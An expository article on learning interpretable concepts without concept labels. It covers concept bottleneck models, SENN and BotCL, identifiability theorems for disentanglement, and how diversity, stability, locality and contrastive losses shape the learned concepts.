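# Learning disentangled concepts without labels: diversity, stability and locality penalties

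## Concepts, disentanglement and learning without labels

Unsupervised concept learning is a family of methods for training neural networks whose decisions people can inspect. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a category through many internal numbers, few of which correspond to anything a person would recognise. A concept-based network makes its decision through a narrow layer of variables, called concepts, each of which should stand for one thing a person could name, such as a yellow head or a curved beak. In the unsupervised version, no one specifies the concepts in advance. Instead, the network's designers add terms to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. These terms push the concepts to differ from one another (diversity), behave consistently (stability) and depend on a limited part of the input (locality).

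Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, define concepts as abstract entities that people can understand, that many data samples share and that bear directly on the prediction. Training a network on a task largely ensures that its variables are relevant to the prediction, but does nothing to make them understandable. A variable can be useful across thousands of images and still mean nothing to anyone. It is therefore safest to call a concept a variable *meant* to stand for one nameable thing, and to leave open whether it does so in any given trained model.

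### From a photograph to a species

Take a classifier that sorts bird photographs into 50 species by way of 20 concepts that nobody has labelled. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, trained a model of this size with a method they call BotCL. Its first part, the concept encoder, turns a photograph into 20 concept activations. Each activation is a number between 0 and 1 that gives how strongly the concept is present. The second part, the classifier, receives those 20 numbers and nothing else, and computes a score for each species $s$:

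$$\text{score}_s = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_{sk}\, t_k$$

Here $t_k$ is the activation of concept $k$ and $w_{sk}$ is the weight that links it to the species. The concept's presence counts in favour of the species if the weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. These weights are the simplest kind of relevance score, and BotCL uses one fixed table of them. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes self-explaining networks, in which a second network computes new relevance scores for every input.

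Wang and colleagues gave their model a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, and five of its concepts picked out different parts of the body, including the head, wing, back and feet. They then set the activation of the yellow-head concept to zero and searched the dataset for the photographs with the most similar activations. The eight closest matches included more black-headed birds than before. Zeroing the feet concept left the eight matches unchanged, which makes sense because most species in the set show their feet. This is more an illustration than a test, since it uses a single photograph, but it gives an idea of what a working concept would look like.

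Training is end-to-end, meaning that the encoder and the classifier learn together. At each step the network predicts the species in a batch of photographs, the loss compares the predictions with the right answers, and back-propagation works out how every parameter in both parts should change to reduce the error. Nobody fixes the concepts in advance, so they take whatever form helps to tell the 50 species apart, and that form need not be readable. Six on/off concepts have 64 possible patterns, so a network could in principle give each species an arbitrary code, with no digit corresponding to a head or a wing, and classify perfectly without using the other 14 concepts. The task loss alone does not favor a readable solution over this one.

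### Concept labels and class labels

Each photograph has one class label, which gives the answer to the task, in this case the species. A concept label records whether a particular concept is present in a photograph, so 20 concepts would need 20 labels per photograph. In this literature, "without supervision" means without concept labels. Class labels are usually available, and Sinha and Zhang describe them as weak supervision for the concepts. BotCL uses class labels both in its classification loss and in a nominally self-supervised term that makes concept activations more similar for photographs of the same species.

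Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list several models whose concepts come from large language models as unsupervised, while Sinha and Zhang count language-model annotation as supervision. Sinha and Zhang's usage seems better, because a label from a language model fixes a concept's meaning in advance, just as a human label does.

Concept bottleneck models are the supervised counterpart. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained theirs on triples of input, concept labels and class label. One version minimises a joint loss,

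$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j}$$

in which the second part pushes activation $j$ towards the label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The names of the concepts arrive with the data. A user who sees that the model has a concept wrong can overwrite the activation and watch the prediction change. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 labelled attributes, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, against 17.5% for a standard network that ignored the concepts, so the readable layer cost a little accuracy.

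The labels behind that result are laborious to collect and rather unreliable. The CUB dataset has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, which makes about 3.7 million judgements, with a single annotator for each photograph. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every photograph of the species the same labels, and kept 112 of the attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-level labels with the original judgements and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. For example, a photograph keeps its leg-colour label even when the bird's legs are out of sight. Worse, a model that recognises the species can get every concept label right by looking it up, so the concept labels are almost equivalent to class labels.

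Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the per-photograph annotations. The best reached 37.5% accuracy on species, compared with more than 70% reported for widely used concept models. Some of the gap may not indicate a flaw in those models, since yes/no annotations are noisy and omit differences of degree that a network can detect in the image. But the annotated concepts alone do not explain the accuracy of models that supposedly use them to predict species.

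### Features found after training

Sparse autoencoders also yield unlabelled features, but researchers usually fit them afterwards, to a model that already exists. They run text through a language model, record the vector of activations $h$ at some layer, and train a small second network to rebuild it. The encoder turns $h$ into a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero. The decoder multiplies $z$ by a dictionary $D$, whose columns are directions in the space of activations, and adds an offset $b$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the common objective as the average, over many activations, of

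$$\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that grows as more of $z$ becomes active. The language model stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, and people interpret a feature by looking up the inputs that activate it most. The method needs no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the technique, used only unlabelled activations and far less computation than the language model's original training.

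The language model makes its predictions without the autoencoder, so a feature may describe the activations well but play no part in the computation. The bird classifier, by contrast, receives only the 20 activations, so its predictions must depend on them, whether or not people can interpret them. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary has recovered the underlying structure.

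### What disentanglement requires

Passing through the concepts is little help if each one is a jumble. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express the alternative as a condition on a single neuron, that is, one variable in a layer of the network. For a concept $c$, a layer $l$ and a neuron $n$, they require

$$\text{Signal}(c, n) = \text{Signal}(c, l)$$

where Signal stands for the information about $c$ that passes through the neuron or the layer. Everything the layer carries about the concept must pass through that one neuron. Rudin and colleagues write the condition down for concepts that a researcher picks in advance. They then carry it over to the unsupervised problem, number 6 on their list of ten challenges, with one change: nobody picks $c$, though it must still be an actual concept. If concept 4 of the bird classifier is the yellow head, then whatever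 the layer carries about yellow heads runs through concept 4.

Read literally, the equation leaves out half of what one wants, which is that each neuron carry only one concept. If a single neuron carried everything about both dining tables and Greek-style buildings, the equation would hold for both concepts, but the neuron would be unreadable. Rudin and colleagues clearly intend to rule this out too, since they reproduce an example of a neuron that responds strongly to exactly this pair and call it impure.

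Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish between a variable encoding *all* of its concept and encoding *only* its concept. Full disentanglement requires both, with each concept in its own variable and each variable devoted to one concept. Training on concept labels promotes the first but does not ensure the second; in the worst case, a variable could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. Almudévar and colleagues therefore penalise whatever a variable contains beyond what its concept label predicts. This penalty requires concept labels, so unsupervised methods have to use substitutes calculated from the network itself, such as how similar the image features behind two concepts are.

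Research on generative models, which learn to produce data, often ties disentanglement to statistical independence, which means that knowing one variable gives no information about another. This is a different requirement, and a doubtful one for natural images. Rudin and colleagues note that beds and lamps often occur in the same scene. Yellow heads and black bodies also occur together on yellow-headed blackbirds, so the activation of one concept helps predict the other even if each has its own variable and depends only on its own part of the bird.

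### The case for doing without concept labels

In some fields, nobody knows the relevant concepts. Rudin and colleagues give the example of metamaterials, whose properties depend on the geometry of a small repeating cell of stiff and soft material. The task is to predict whether a given cell produces a band gap, a range of frequencies that cannot travel through the material. The geometric patterns responsible have generally not been defined beforehand, so they cannot be labeled. A network that represented each pattern in its own neuron could show materials scientists which patterns to examine. The result is hard to check, however, because there are no true labels to compare it with and the experts often do not know the patterns either.

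Natural scenes have the opposite problem, too many concepts. In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) claim that labelling every sample by hand is impossible for even a moderately large dataset. The 3.7 million judgements in CUB suggest that this is too strong, and language models have since made labels cheaper. They also object that hand-made labels limit the concepts to those people can think of. Cheaper labels don't remove this limit, because a human or machine annotator still needs to have a concept before applying it.

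Existing labels also cover only what some task requires, typically the objects in an image, and leave out the lighting or the style of the furniture. According to Rudin and colleagues, an earlier study of skin lesions found that the attributes in a standard dataset might lack the key concept that a network used to judge malignancy. If so, a model restricted to those attributes would have had to do without that concept or encode it in an attribute labelled as something else.

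However, a concept learned without labels has no name, so somebody has to look at the photographs that activate concept 7, for example, and decide what they have in common. The designer also doesn't control which concepts the network learns, and Sinha and Zhang rate such models as less trustworthy for that reason. They also report a study of dash-camera footage in which the learned concepts responded to the background and not to red lights. A more basic worry is that several different sets of concepts may fit the data equally well.

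### The loss as a sum

Koh and colleagues point out that as $\lambda$ approaches zero, their joint model turns back into a standard network. Removing the concept labels has the same effect, unless something else shapes the concepts. Rudin and colleagues give the general recipe for interpretable models: minimise the average prediction loss plus a constant times an interpretability penalty. For unlabelled concepts the penalty divides into parts:

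$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{info}} L_{\text{info}} + \lambda_{\text{div}} L_{\text{div}} + \lambda_{\text{stab}} L_{\text{stab}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}} L_{\text{loc}}$$

The task loss measures errors in predicting the species. The information term keeps the activations from discarding too much of the photograph, for example by requiring a decoder to reconstruct it from them. The last three terms are the diversity, stability and locality penalties, and each $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

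A model need not have a separate penalty for each of diversity, stability and locality. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola combine a classification loss with reconstruction and stability terms, and obtain diversity through sparsity, which keeps most activations near zero. Wang and colleagues use one term to make concepts distinct, another to make them consistent, and a third to push activations towards 0 or 1. Their model shows where in the image it finds each concept, but no term in the loss limits the size of that region.

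A penalty discourages a fault without forbidding it. Suppose that $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ is 0.1 and that removing a duplicate concept would lower $L_{\text{div}}$ by 0.5. The weighted penalty would fall by 0.05, so the total loss would fall only if the other terms rose by less than that. A duplicate will therefore remain if it improves species prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The diversity penalty targets duplicate concepts, as when concepts 4 and 11 both respond to yellow heads, leaving only 19 distinct concepts out of 20. The stability penalty targets inconsistent concepts or explanations, as when concept 7 marks wing bars in one photograph and tail feathers in the next, or when a slight change in brightness reverses a relevance score. The locality penalty targets concepts that depend on the whole input, as when concept 13 responds to the bird, the branch and the sky together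 and nobody can tell which part activated it.

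## When unlabelled data can determine the concepts

Before choosing penalties, the designer of a concept-based network has to decide which assumption is meant to single out the right concepts, because without concept labels only the data and that assumption can determine them. The concepts are identifiable if the data and the assumption together allow only one set, up to order and scale. If they allow several, a low loss is no evidence that training has found the right set, because a wrong set can reach the same loss.

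The theory assumes that a few hidden factors take random values $z$, which a fixed function $f$, called the generator, turns into an image $x = f(z)$. In a bird photograph, the factors might include the bird's size and the brightness of the light. The concept encoder receives only $x$ and has to recover the factors from it.

### The rotation problem

Take two independent factors, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for light, each following the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now mix them:

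$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The variable $u$ is high for large birds in bright light, and $v$ is high for large birds in dim light. Nobody would choose either as a concept. But the joint density of the original pair is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and a line of algebra gives $u^2 + v^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$. The mixing turns the plane by 45 degrees and flips an axis, without stretching anything, so $u$ and $v$ are also two independent standard normal variables. A generator that takes $u$ and $v$, converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then applies $f$ produces exactly the same distribution of images. Any loss computed from that distribution is equal for both pairs, however much data there is. Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

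The species labels alone do not determine the concepts. A linear classifier that computes $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ can get the same score from the mixtures by using the weights $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt2$, so the task loss doesn't change either.

If the factors are not normal, the data can distinguish $(z_1, z_2)$ from $(u, v)$. Suppose each factor is uniform on an interval. The pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ then fill a square, while the pairs $(u, v)$ fill a diamond, where an extreme value of $u$ forces $v$ towards the middle. So $u$ and $v$ are dependent, and a test for independence can reject them. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classical result for linear generators, that independent factors are identifiable up to order and scale if at most one of them is normal. The term in BotCL that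 pushes activations towards 0 or 1 helps in a similar way, since it penalises the intermediate values produced by mixing two on/off concepts.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem returns with a nonlinear generator, even for uniform factors. If we stretch each of two factors until it is normal, rotate the pair, and squeeze each result back until it is uniform, we get two independent uniform variables that each depend on both original factors.

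Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the general version. Let there be at least two factors with a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that they are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $h$, from the range of the factors to itself, such that $h(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

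$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every variable in $h(z)$ depends on every factor in $z$, so a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish $z$ from $h(z)$.

The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the generator is unrestricted and that only the images are available. The researchers conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data, and that real data may have structure that such assumptions can exploit.

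Class labels can supply some of what is missing. Buchholz and colleagues describe earlier work that identified the factors behind arbitrary nonlinear generators using an extra observed variable, such as a class label. That work required the factors to be independent within each class and to meet further conditions on their distribution. The rotation example helps show why this works. Within one species, the covariance of $u$ and $v$ is half the difference between the variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$. If size varies little within the species and light varies a lot, the mixtures are clearly dependent. But the task loss does not measure this dependence, so the model would need a further loss term for independence within classes.

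### The β-VAE and 12,000 trained models

When Locatello and colleagues wrote, independence was the usual assumption and the β-VAE was the standard way to impose it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns an image into a distribution $q(z|x)$ over its internal variables, typically a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each variable. A decoder then rebuilds the image from a random sample. The β-VAE minimises

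$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and $p(z)$ is a target distribution of independent standard normal variables. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives an ordinary VAE, and larger values penalise divergence from the target more heavily.

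Averaged over all images, the KL term splits into three parts. The first is the information that the variables carry about the image. The second is the total correlation, $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\prod_j q(z_j))$, which is zero only if the variables are independent. The third measures how far each variable's distribution is from normal. Raising $\beta$ therefore penalises dependence more heavily, but it also penalises the information that the variables carry, and this tends to blur the reconstructions. Two successors, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise the total correlation directly.

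Locatello and colleagues compared six methods of this family on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They trained more than 12,000 models with the same architecture, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 seeds for each combination of method, strength and image set. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remainder came from the seed, and a model with a good seed and a poor strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength.

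This would matter less if we could recognise good runs without labels, but reconstruction error and similar quantities helped little. The team also chose settings on a dataset with known factors and applied them to another dataset. These settings matched or beat a randomly picked model 59.3% of the time under the same score and 54.9% under a different one, compared with 80.7% on the original dataset with a new seed. The images were toy-like, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Still, if seeds matter this much on simple images, a single successful run on photographs is weak evidence for a method.

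Another problem was that the penalties acted on variables sampled from $q(z|x)$, whereas a user normally takes the mean of each variable as its activation. As the penalty grew, the sampled variables generally became less dependent on one another, as intended, but for most methods the means became *more* dependent.

### Beds, lamps and the wrong independent pair

Even a perfectly enforced independence penalty can lead to the wrong concepts. In the example of beds and lamps, suppose that 40 of 100 indoor photographs show both, 40 show neither, 10 show only a bed and 10 show only a lamp. A lamp then appears in 80% of the photographs with a bed and 20% of those without, so the two concepts are dependent.

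We can replace "lamp" with a variable called "match", which is on when the photograph has both objects or neither. Match is on in 80% of the photographs with a bed and in 80% of those without, so bed and match are independent. Together they still determine whether there is a lamp. The total correlation is about 0.28 bits for bed and lamp, but zero for bed and match, so the penalty favours bed and match over the pair people would choose. Pushing activations towards 0 or 1 does not help, because match, like lamp, is either on or off.

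*Longitudinal Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives the medical example of gender and brain size, which both influence the shape of the brain and are highly correlated. A method that looks for two independent directions can find two, but what either one means would be unclear. Rudin and colleagues suggest that dependence between objects may be one reason why the generative models of the time handled faces and single objects but not whole scenes. Another obstacle they mention is that a scene may contain several objects of the same type, which is hard to express with one continuous variable.

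### Concepts as orthogonal influences

An alternative is to define concepts by what they do to the image, regardless of how often they occur together. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) had already moved in this direction, treating a property as disentangled if changing it means changing a single internal variable. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turn the idea into a theorem about identifiability. Change factor $z_i$ slightly and record how much every pixel changes. The resulting list of numbers is the vector $\partial f/\partial z_i$, one column of the generator's Jacobian matrix. A concept, on their definition, is a factor whose vector is at right angles to that of every other factor, at every point:

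$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i \neq j$$

If $z_1$ changes one pixel of a two-pixel image by 2 units and $z_2$ changes the other by 1, their vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a dot product of 0. The vectors for the mixtures $u$ and $v$ are $(2, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(2, -1)/\sqrt2$, with a dot product of 1.5, so they are not orthogonal. But if both factors had changed their pixels by the same amount, the mixtures' vectors would have been orthogonal too. Orthogonality therefore has to be combined with an assumption about the values that the factors take.

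Simon and colleagues offer two such assumptions. The more familiar one, used in the linear case, is that the factors are independent and at most one is normal. The other allows dependent factors if they have a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a high mountain is both high and warm. The possible combinations must fill a box once each factor is rescaled separately. Uniform factors of equal strength meet this condition, but their mixtures fill a diamond, which lacks the combinations at the corners of the box. Both assumptions exclude the original example with two normal factors.

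Under the box condition, the data can determine which of several equally orthogonal descriptions gives the concepts. For example, we can describe a ball's position by its $x$ and $y$ coordinates or by its distance and direction from a central point. On a rectangular field, every $x$ occurs with every $y$, but the greatest distances occur only towards the corners, so $x$ and $y$ are the concepts. On the bend of a running track, every distance from the centre of the bend occurs with every direction, but not every $x$ occurs with every $y$, so distance and direction are the concepts.

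Two further conditions are easy to overlook. First, the generator must be very smooth (analytic) and must behave well at the ends of each factor's range, so that pushing one factor to its extreme does not cancel the effect of another. This matters because Buchholz and colleagues used polar coordinates to construct false solutions for orthogonal generators whenever the data distribution looks the same from every direction, and proved only a local form of identifiability for such generators. Second, changing several factors together must not produce any effect that cannot be worked out from changing them one at a time.

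The proof compares two sets of factors that explain the same images. The map between them takes one box onto the other, with faces going to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, orthogonality allows the factors only to be reordered or have their signs reversed. All directions meet at a corner, where the condition on joint effects extends this result from single factors to combinations. Smoothness then extends it to the whole box. The two sets can therefore differ only in the order of the factors and the scale of each, which may be stretched unevenly. Without the condition on joint effects, the argument would apply only to the edges. Simon and colleagues justify this condition as part of what it means to be a separate concept. They also regard orthogonality as a definition, which no dataset could confirm.

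Their main experiment used 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that assign an exact probability to each data point. The data were short vectors of numbers from generators with three, six or nine factors, built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Half of the networks were trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects. All fitted the data about equally well, but with six independent factors, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it. Results for dependent factors were similar. Recovery was worse with nine factors, partly because training got stuck in solutions that were orthogonal locally but folded over themselves globally. The experiment confirms the theory where its assumptions hold, but it does not extend to photographs, because computing the full Jacobian for them at every training step takes too much computation.

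β-VAEs sometimes work even though rotation leaves their target distribution unchanged. Simon and colleagues favour the explanation that a β-VAE gives each variable a separate variance, which earlier analyses had linked to orthogonal effects. In a smaller experiment, they replaced this part with a more flexible distribution and kept the independence pressure. A disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes, averaged over ten seeds, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes. The flexible distribution may also be harder to train, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but it suggests that independence had been credited with an effect that came from something else.

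### Whether the new theorem contradicts the old one

Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with that of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues allow any generator, and their entangled variables $h(z)$ need one that first undoes $h$. The effects of such a generator are generally not orthogonal, so Simon and colleagues' assumptions exclude it. They have replaced one assumption with several others, which the 2018 paper said would be necessary.

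Some concepts that people use clearly violate the new assumptions, and it remains open whether others satisfy them. For example, brighter light and paler plumage both raise the pixel values of a bird's head, so the dot product of their effects is positive, although anyone can tell lighting from plumage. The box condition is also hard to meet for bird species, because many combinations of head and body colour never occur. Simon and colleagues accept that a model cannot separate two factors without further supervision if the factors never vary separately in the data.

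### From assumptions to penalties

Each assumption suggests something to add to the training, and each has cases where it fails.

| Assumption about the concepts | What the designer adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| They are statistically independent | A diversity penalty on dependence, such as total correlation | Beds and lamps |
| They affect the image in orthogonal directions | A diversity penalty on overlapping effects | Lighting and plumage |
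| Each belongs to a limited region | A locality penalty | The weather, or the style of a room |
| A known change leaves them as they were | A stability penalty | Changes that do alter the concept |
| Every combination occurs | More varied data | Traits that always go together |

Locality is closely related to orthogonality, because if two factors change separate sets of pixels, every term in the dot product of those changes is zero. But a locality penalty usually limits what the encoder reads, while the theorem concerns what each factor changes in the image, so the theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply.

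Stability penalties can add information that the separate images do not contain. For example, someone might train a model on two photographs of the same bird in different light and require the plumage concepts to agree. This is a form of weak supervision, which often makes it possible to identify concepts under much more general generators, according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026).

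The theorems require their conditions to hold exactly, whereas a penalty only discourages violations. Training with several seeds and comparing the learned concepts is therefore a useful check. Sparse autoencoders often fail it by learning different concepts from different seeds. If the runs disagree, the data, the assumption and the optimiser together do not determine the concepts. Agreement is less informative, because every run could share the same mistaken assumption.

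### Unique factors and recognisable ones

Even if a model recovers the one set of factors that fits, people may not recognise them. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) separate the factors that generate the data from the vocabulary of the person who reads the explanation. For example, the factors that make an apple look ripe are biological processes that most people know nothing about. Everyone understands "redness", but it causes none of this. Vocabularies also differ between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients.

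Marconato and colleagues call a model's concepts aligned with a person's if they meet two conditions. First, each of the model's variables must depend on only one of the person's concepts, which is disentanglement measured against that person's vocabulary. Second, the variable must be related to that concept in a simple way. In the basic case, its average value must always rise or always fall as the concept increases. Without the second condition, a variable could depend only on size but have similar values for small and large birds and a different value for medium ones, and the person could not work out what the variable meant by watching it change.

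The theorem of Simon and colleagues largely meets both conditions, since it allows each factor only to be stretched or reversed, which preserves order. But it applies to the factors that generated the data and does not connect them to anyone's vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues similarly say it is unclear how sparsity and orthogonality penalties in training relate to interpretability. Their own account is a mathematical framework and not a study of human readers, but it implies that measuring alignment requires annotations from the person concerned, which unsupervised methods were meant to avoid.

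## Building the concept layer and choosing what it must preserve

Before adding any penalty, the designer has to build the concept layer and decide what information it must keep. The bird classifier reduces a photograph of about 50,000 pixels to 20 activations. These must keep enough information to tell the species apart, but if they keep everything, they may be as hard to read as the pixels. The main designs differ in what the activations must preserve and in whether other information can bypass the concept layer and reach the prediction.

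### The self-explaining neural network

The self-explaining neural network (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is a generalisation of linear regression. People can read a linear model because each input is something measurable, each coefficient gives the size and direction of its effect, and the effects simply add up. SENN keeps the sum but computes both of its ingredients with neural networks:

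$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h$ is the concept encoder and $\theta$ is the network that computes the relevance scores for each image. Suppose the yellow-head concept has an activation of 0.9 and a relevance of 2 for some species, and the wing-bar concept has an activation of 0.5 and a relevance of −1. They contribute 1.8 and −0.5, so the species scores 1.3. The explanation is the list of activations and relevance scores for the predicted class.

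The weak point is that $\theta$ is so flexible. If a model had a single concept whose activation was 1 for every image, $f(x)$ would equal $\theta(x)$, so an opaque network would make the whole decision and the concept would mean nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that an unconstrained $\theta$ leaves the model no more interpretable than any deep network, and they add a stability penalty so that relevance scores change slowly between similar inputs. Even so, they rely mainly on $\theta$ for the model's power and generally give it a larger network than the encoder.

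They set three requirements for the concepts. Fidelity means that the activations preserve the relevant information in the input, diversity that a few non-overlapping concepts can represent it, and grounding that people can immediately understand each concept. For fidelity, a decoder rebuilds the image from the activations, giving a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the reconstruction error $L_h$ joins the loss:

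$$L_y(f(x), y) + \lambda L_\theta(f) + \xi L_h(x, \hat{x})$$

Here $L_y$ is the classification loss and $L_\theta$ is the stability penalty. Diversity comes from sparsity. The researchers handle grounding after training, without a loss term, by representing each concept with the few training images that activate it most.

On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the images that most strongly activated one concept shared a diagonal stroke, found mostly in 7s, and another concept responded mainly to stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the concepts responded to dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The explanations helped diagnose one CIFAR-10 error, in which the network mistook a deer for a ship, apparently because the blue background counted against "deer". Accuracy was 99.0% on the digits and 78.6% on CIFAR-10, in line with ordinary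 networks of similar size. The paper's other experiments used the raw inputs as concepts, so they provide no evidence about learned ones.

Top-activating images also do not show which feature activates the concept, as Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*. If the images are all of yellow-headed blackbirds, the concept could be the head, the black body or the reeds behind. Parekh and colleagues therefore use a pretrained image generator as the decoder, and train a small network to translate concept activations into the generator's input. A user can then raise one activation and see how the picture changes. This requires a good generator for the kind of image in question. The change also depends on the translation, so it does not directly show what the encoder detects.

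### When reconstruction works

BotCL has a version with a reconstruction loss, which Wang and colleagues define over a batch $B$ of images as

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \|D(t) - x\|^2$$

The decoder $D$ receives only the concept activations $t$. Wang and colleagues argue that this works when the visual elements are strongly tied to a position. A handwritten 7 almost always has its sharp angle at the top right, so a decoder given the activation for "sharp angle" can draw the angle in the right place.

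A bird can be anywhere in a natural photograph. If two photographs differ only in whether the bird is on the left or the right, and the activations correctly record the same head, wings and feet in both, the decoder gets the same input twice. The squared error is then smallest when the decoder outputs the average of the two photographs, with a faint bird on each side. The error can fall further only if the activations also record the bird's position, which is irrelevant to the species and makes the concepts harder to read.

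The alternative in BotCL is a contrastive loss, which compares the activations of different images. The accuracy figures from Wang and colleagues are:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | SENN | BotCL, reconstruction | BotCL, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.731 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.740 |
| ImageNet, first 200 classes | 0.786 | 0.673 | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
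| Synthetic shapes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.785 | 0.998 |

The gap is largest on the synthetic shapes. Only five of the 15 shapes determine the classes, so a reconstruction loss also rewards the model for recording the ten that are noise. On MNIST, where position is predictable, reconstruction does better, but only by 0.3 points, which is weak support for the other half of the argument.

SENN also uses reconstruction, yet it scores 0.984 on the shapes, probably because its relevance network receives the image itself and can make up for poor concepts. BotCL's classifier receives only the concept activations, so its accuracy is a better guide to what they contain.

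Reconstruction can also require too many computing resources. In *C-SENN*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) could not run the original SENN on a dataset of street scenes labelled with driving actions. Their earlier variant replaced the decoder with a small network that predicts whether a set of activations and a set of image features come from the same image. Contrastive losses raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from that variant's 0.539 to 0.618. A concept bottleneck model trained on human concept labels scored 0.610.

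### Contrast between classes

BotCL's contrastive loss first rescales the activations from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, with $\hat{t} = 2t - 1$. For each pair of images in a batch, it computes

$$J = \begin{cases} \sigma(\hat{t}^\top \hat{t}') & \text{if the two images share a class} \\ 1 - \sigma(\hat{t}^\top \hat{t}') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and adds up $-\log J$, with weights that correct for the relative frequency of the two kinds of pair. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. With 20 on/off concepts, the product $\hat{t}^\top \hat{t}'$ is the number of concepts on which the images agree minus the number on which they differ. Two photographs of one species that agree on all 20 have a product of 20 and almost no loss.

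But the loss also penalises similarity between species. Suppose two kinds of blackbird really match on 15 of the 20 concepts. Their product is 10 and the loss for the pair is about 10, compared with 0.7 if they matched on only half. The loss is therefore lower when the activations make related species look less alike than they are. With 50 species, some pairs must still match on more than half the concepts, because at most 40 patterns of 20 concepts can be chosen so that no two match on more than half. With only two classes, the patterns can be exactly opposite, which gives the lowest loss but makes every concept a copy of the class label or its reverse.

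This makes the contrastive loss a reasonable choice for natural photographs in many classes, and a risky one for a yes/no diagnosis. Wang and colleagues found that the loss nearly always improved accuracy, most clearly on CUB200 and the synthetic shapes. The accuracy gain is a good reason to use it, but does not show that the concepts are any more recognisable. Sawada and Nakamura's contrastive model learned 21 concepts that overlapped little with one another but also correlated little with the dataset's 21 human concept labels. Some responded to the right-hand side or the bottom of objects. The researchers see such concepts as a possible source of new insights, but they could equally be hard to use.

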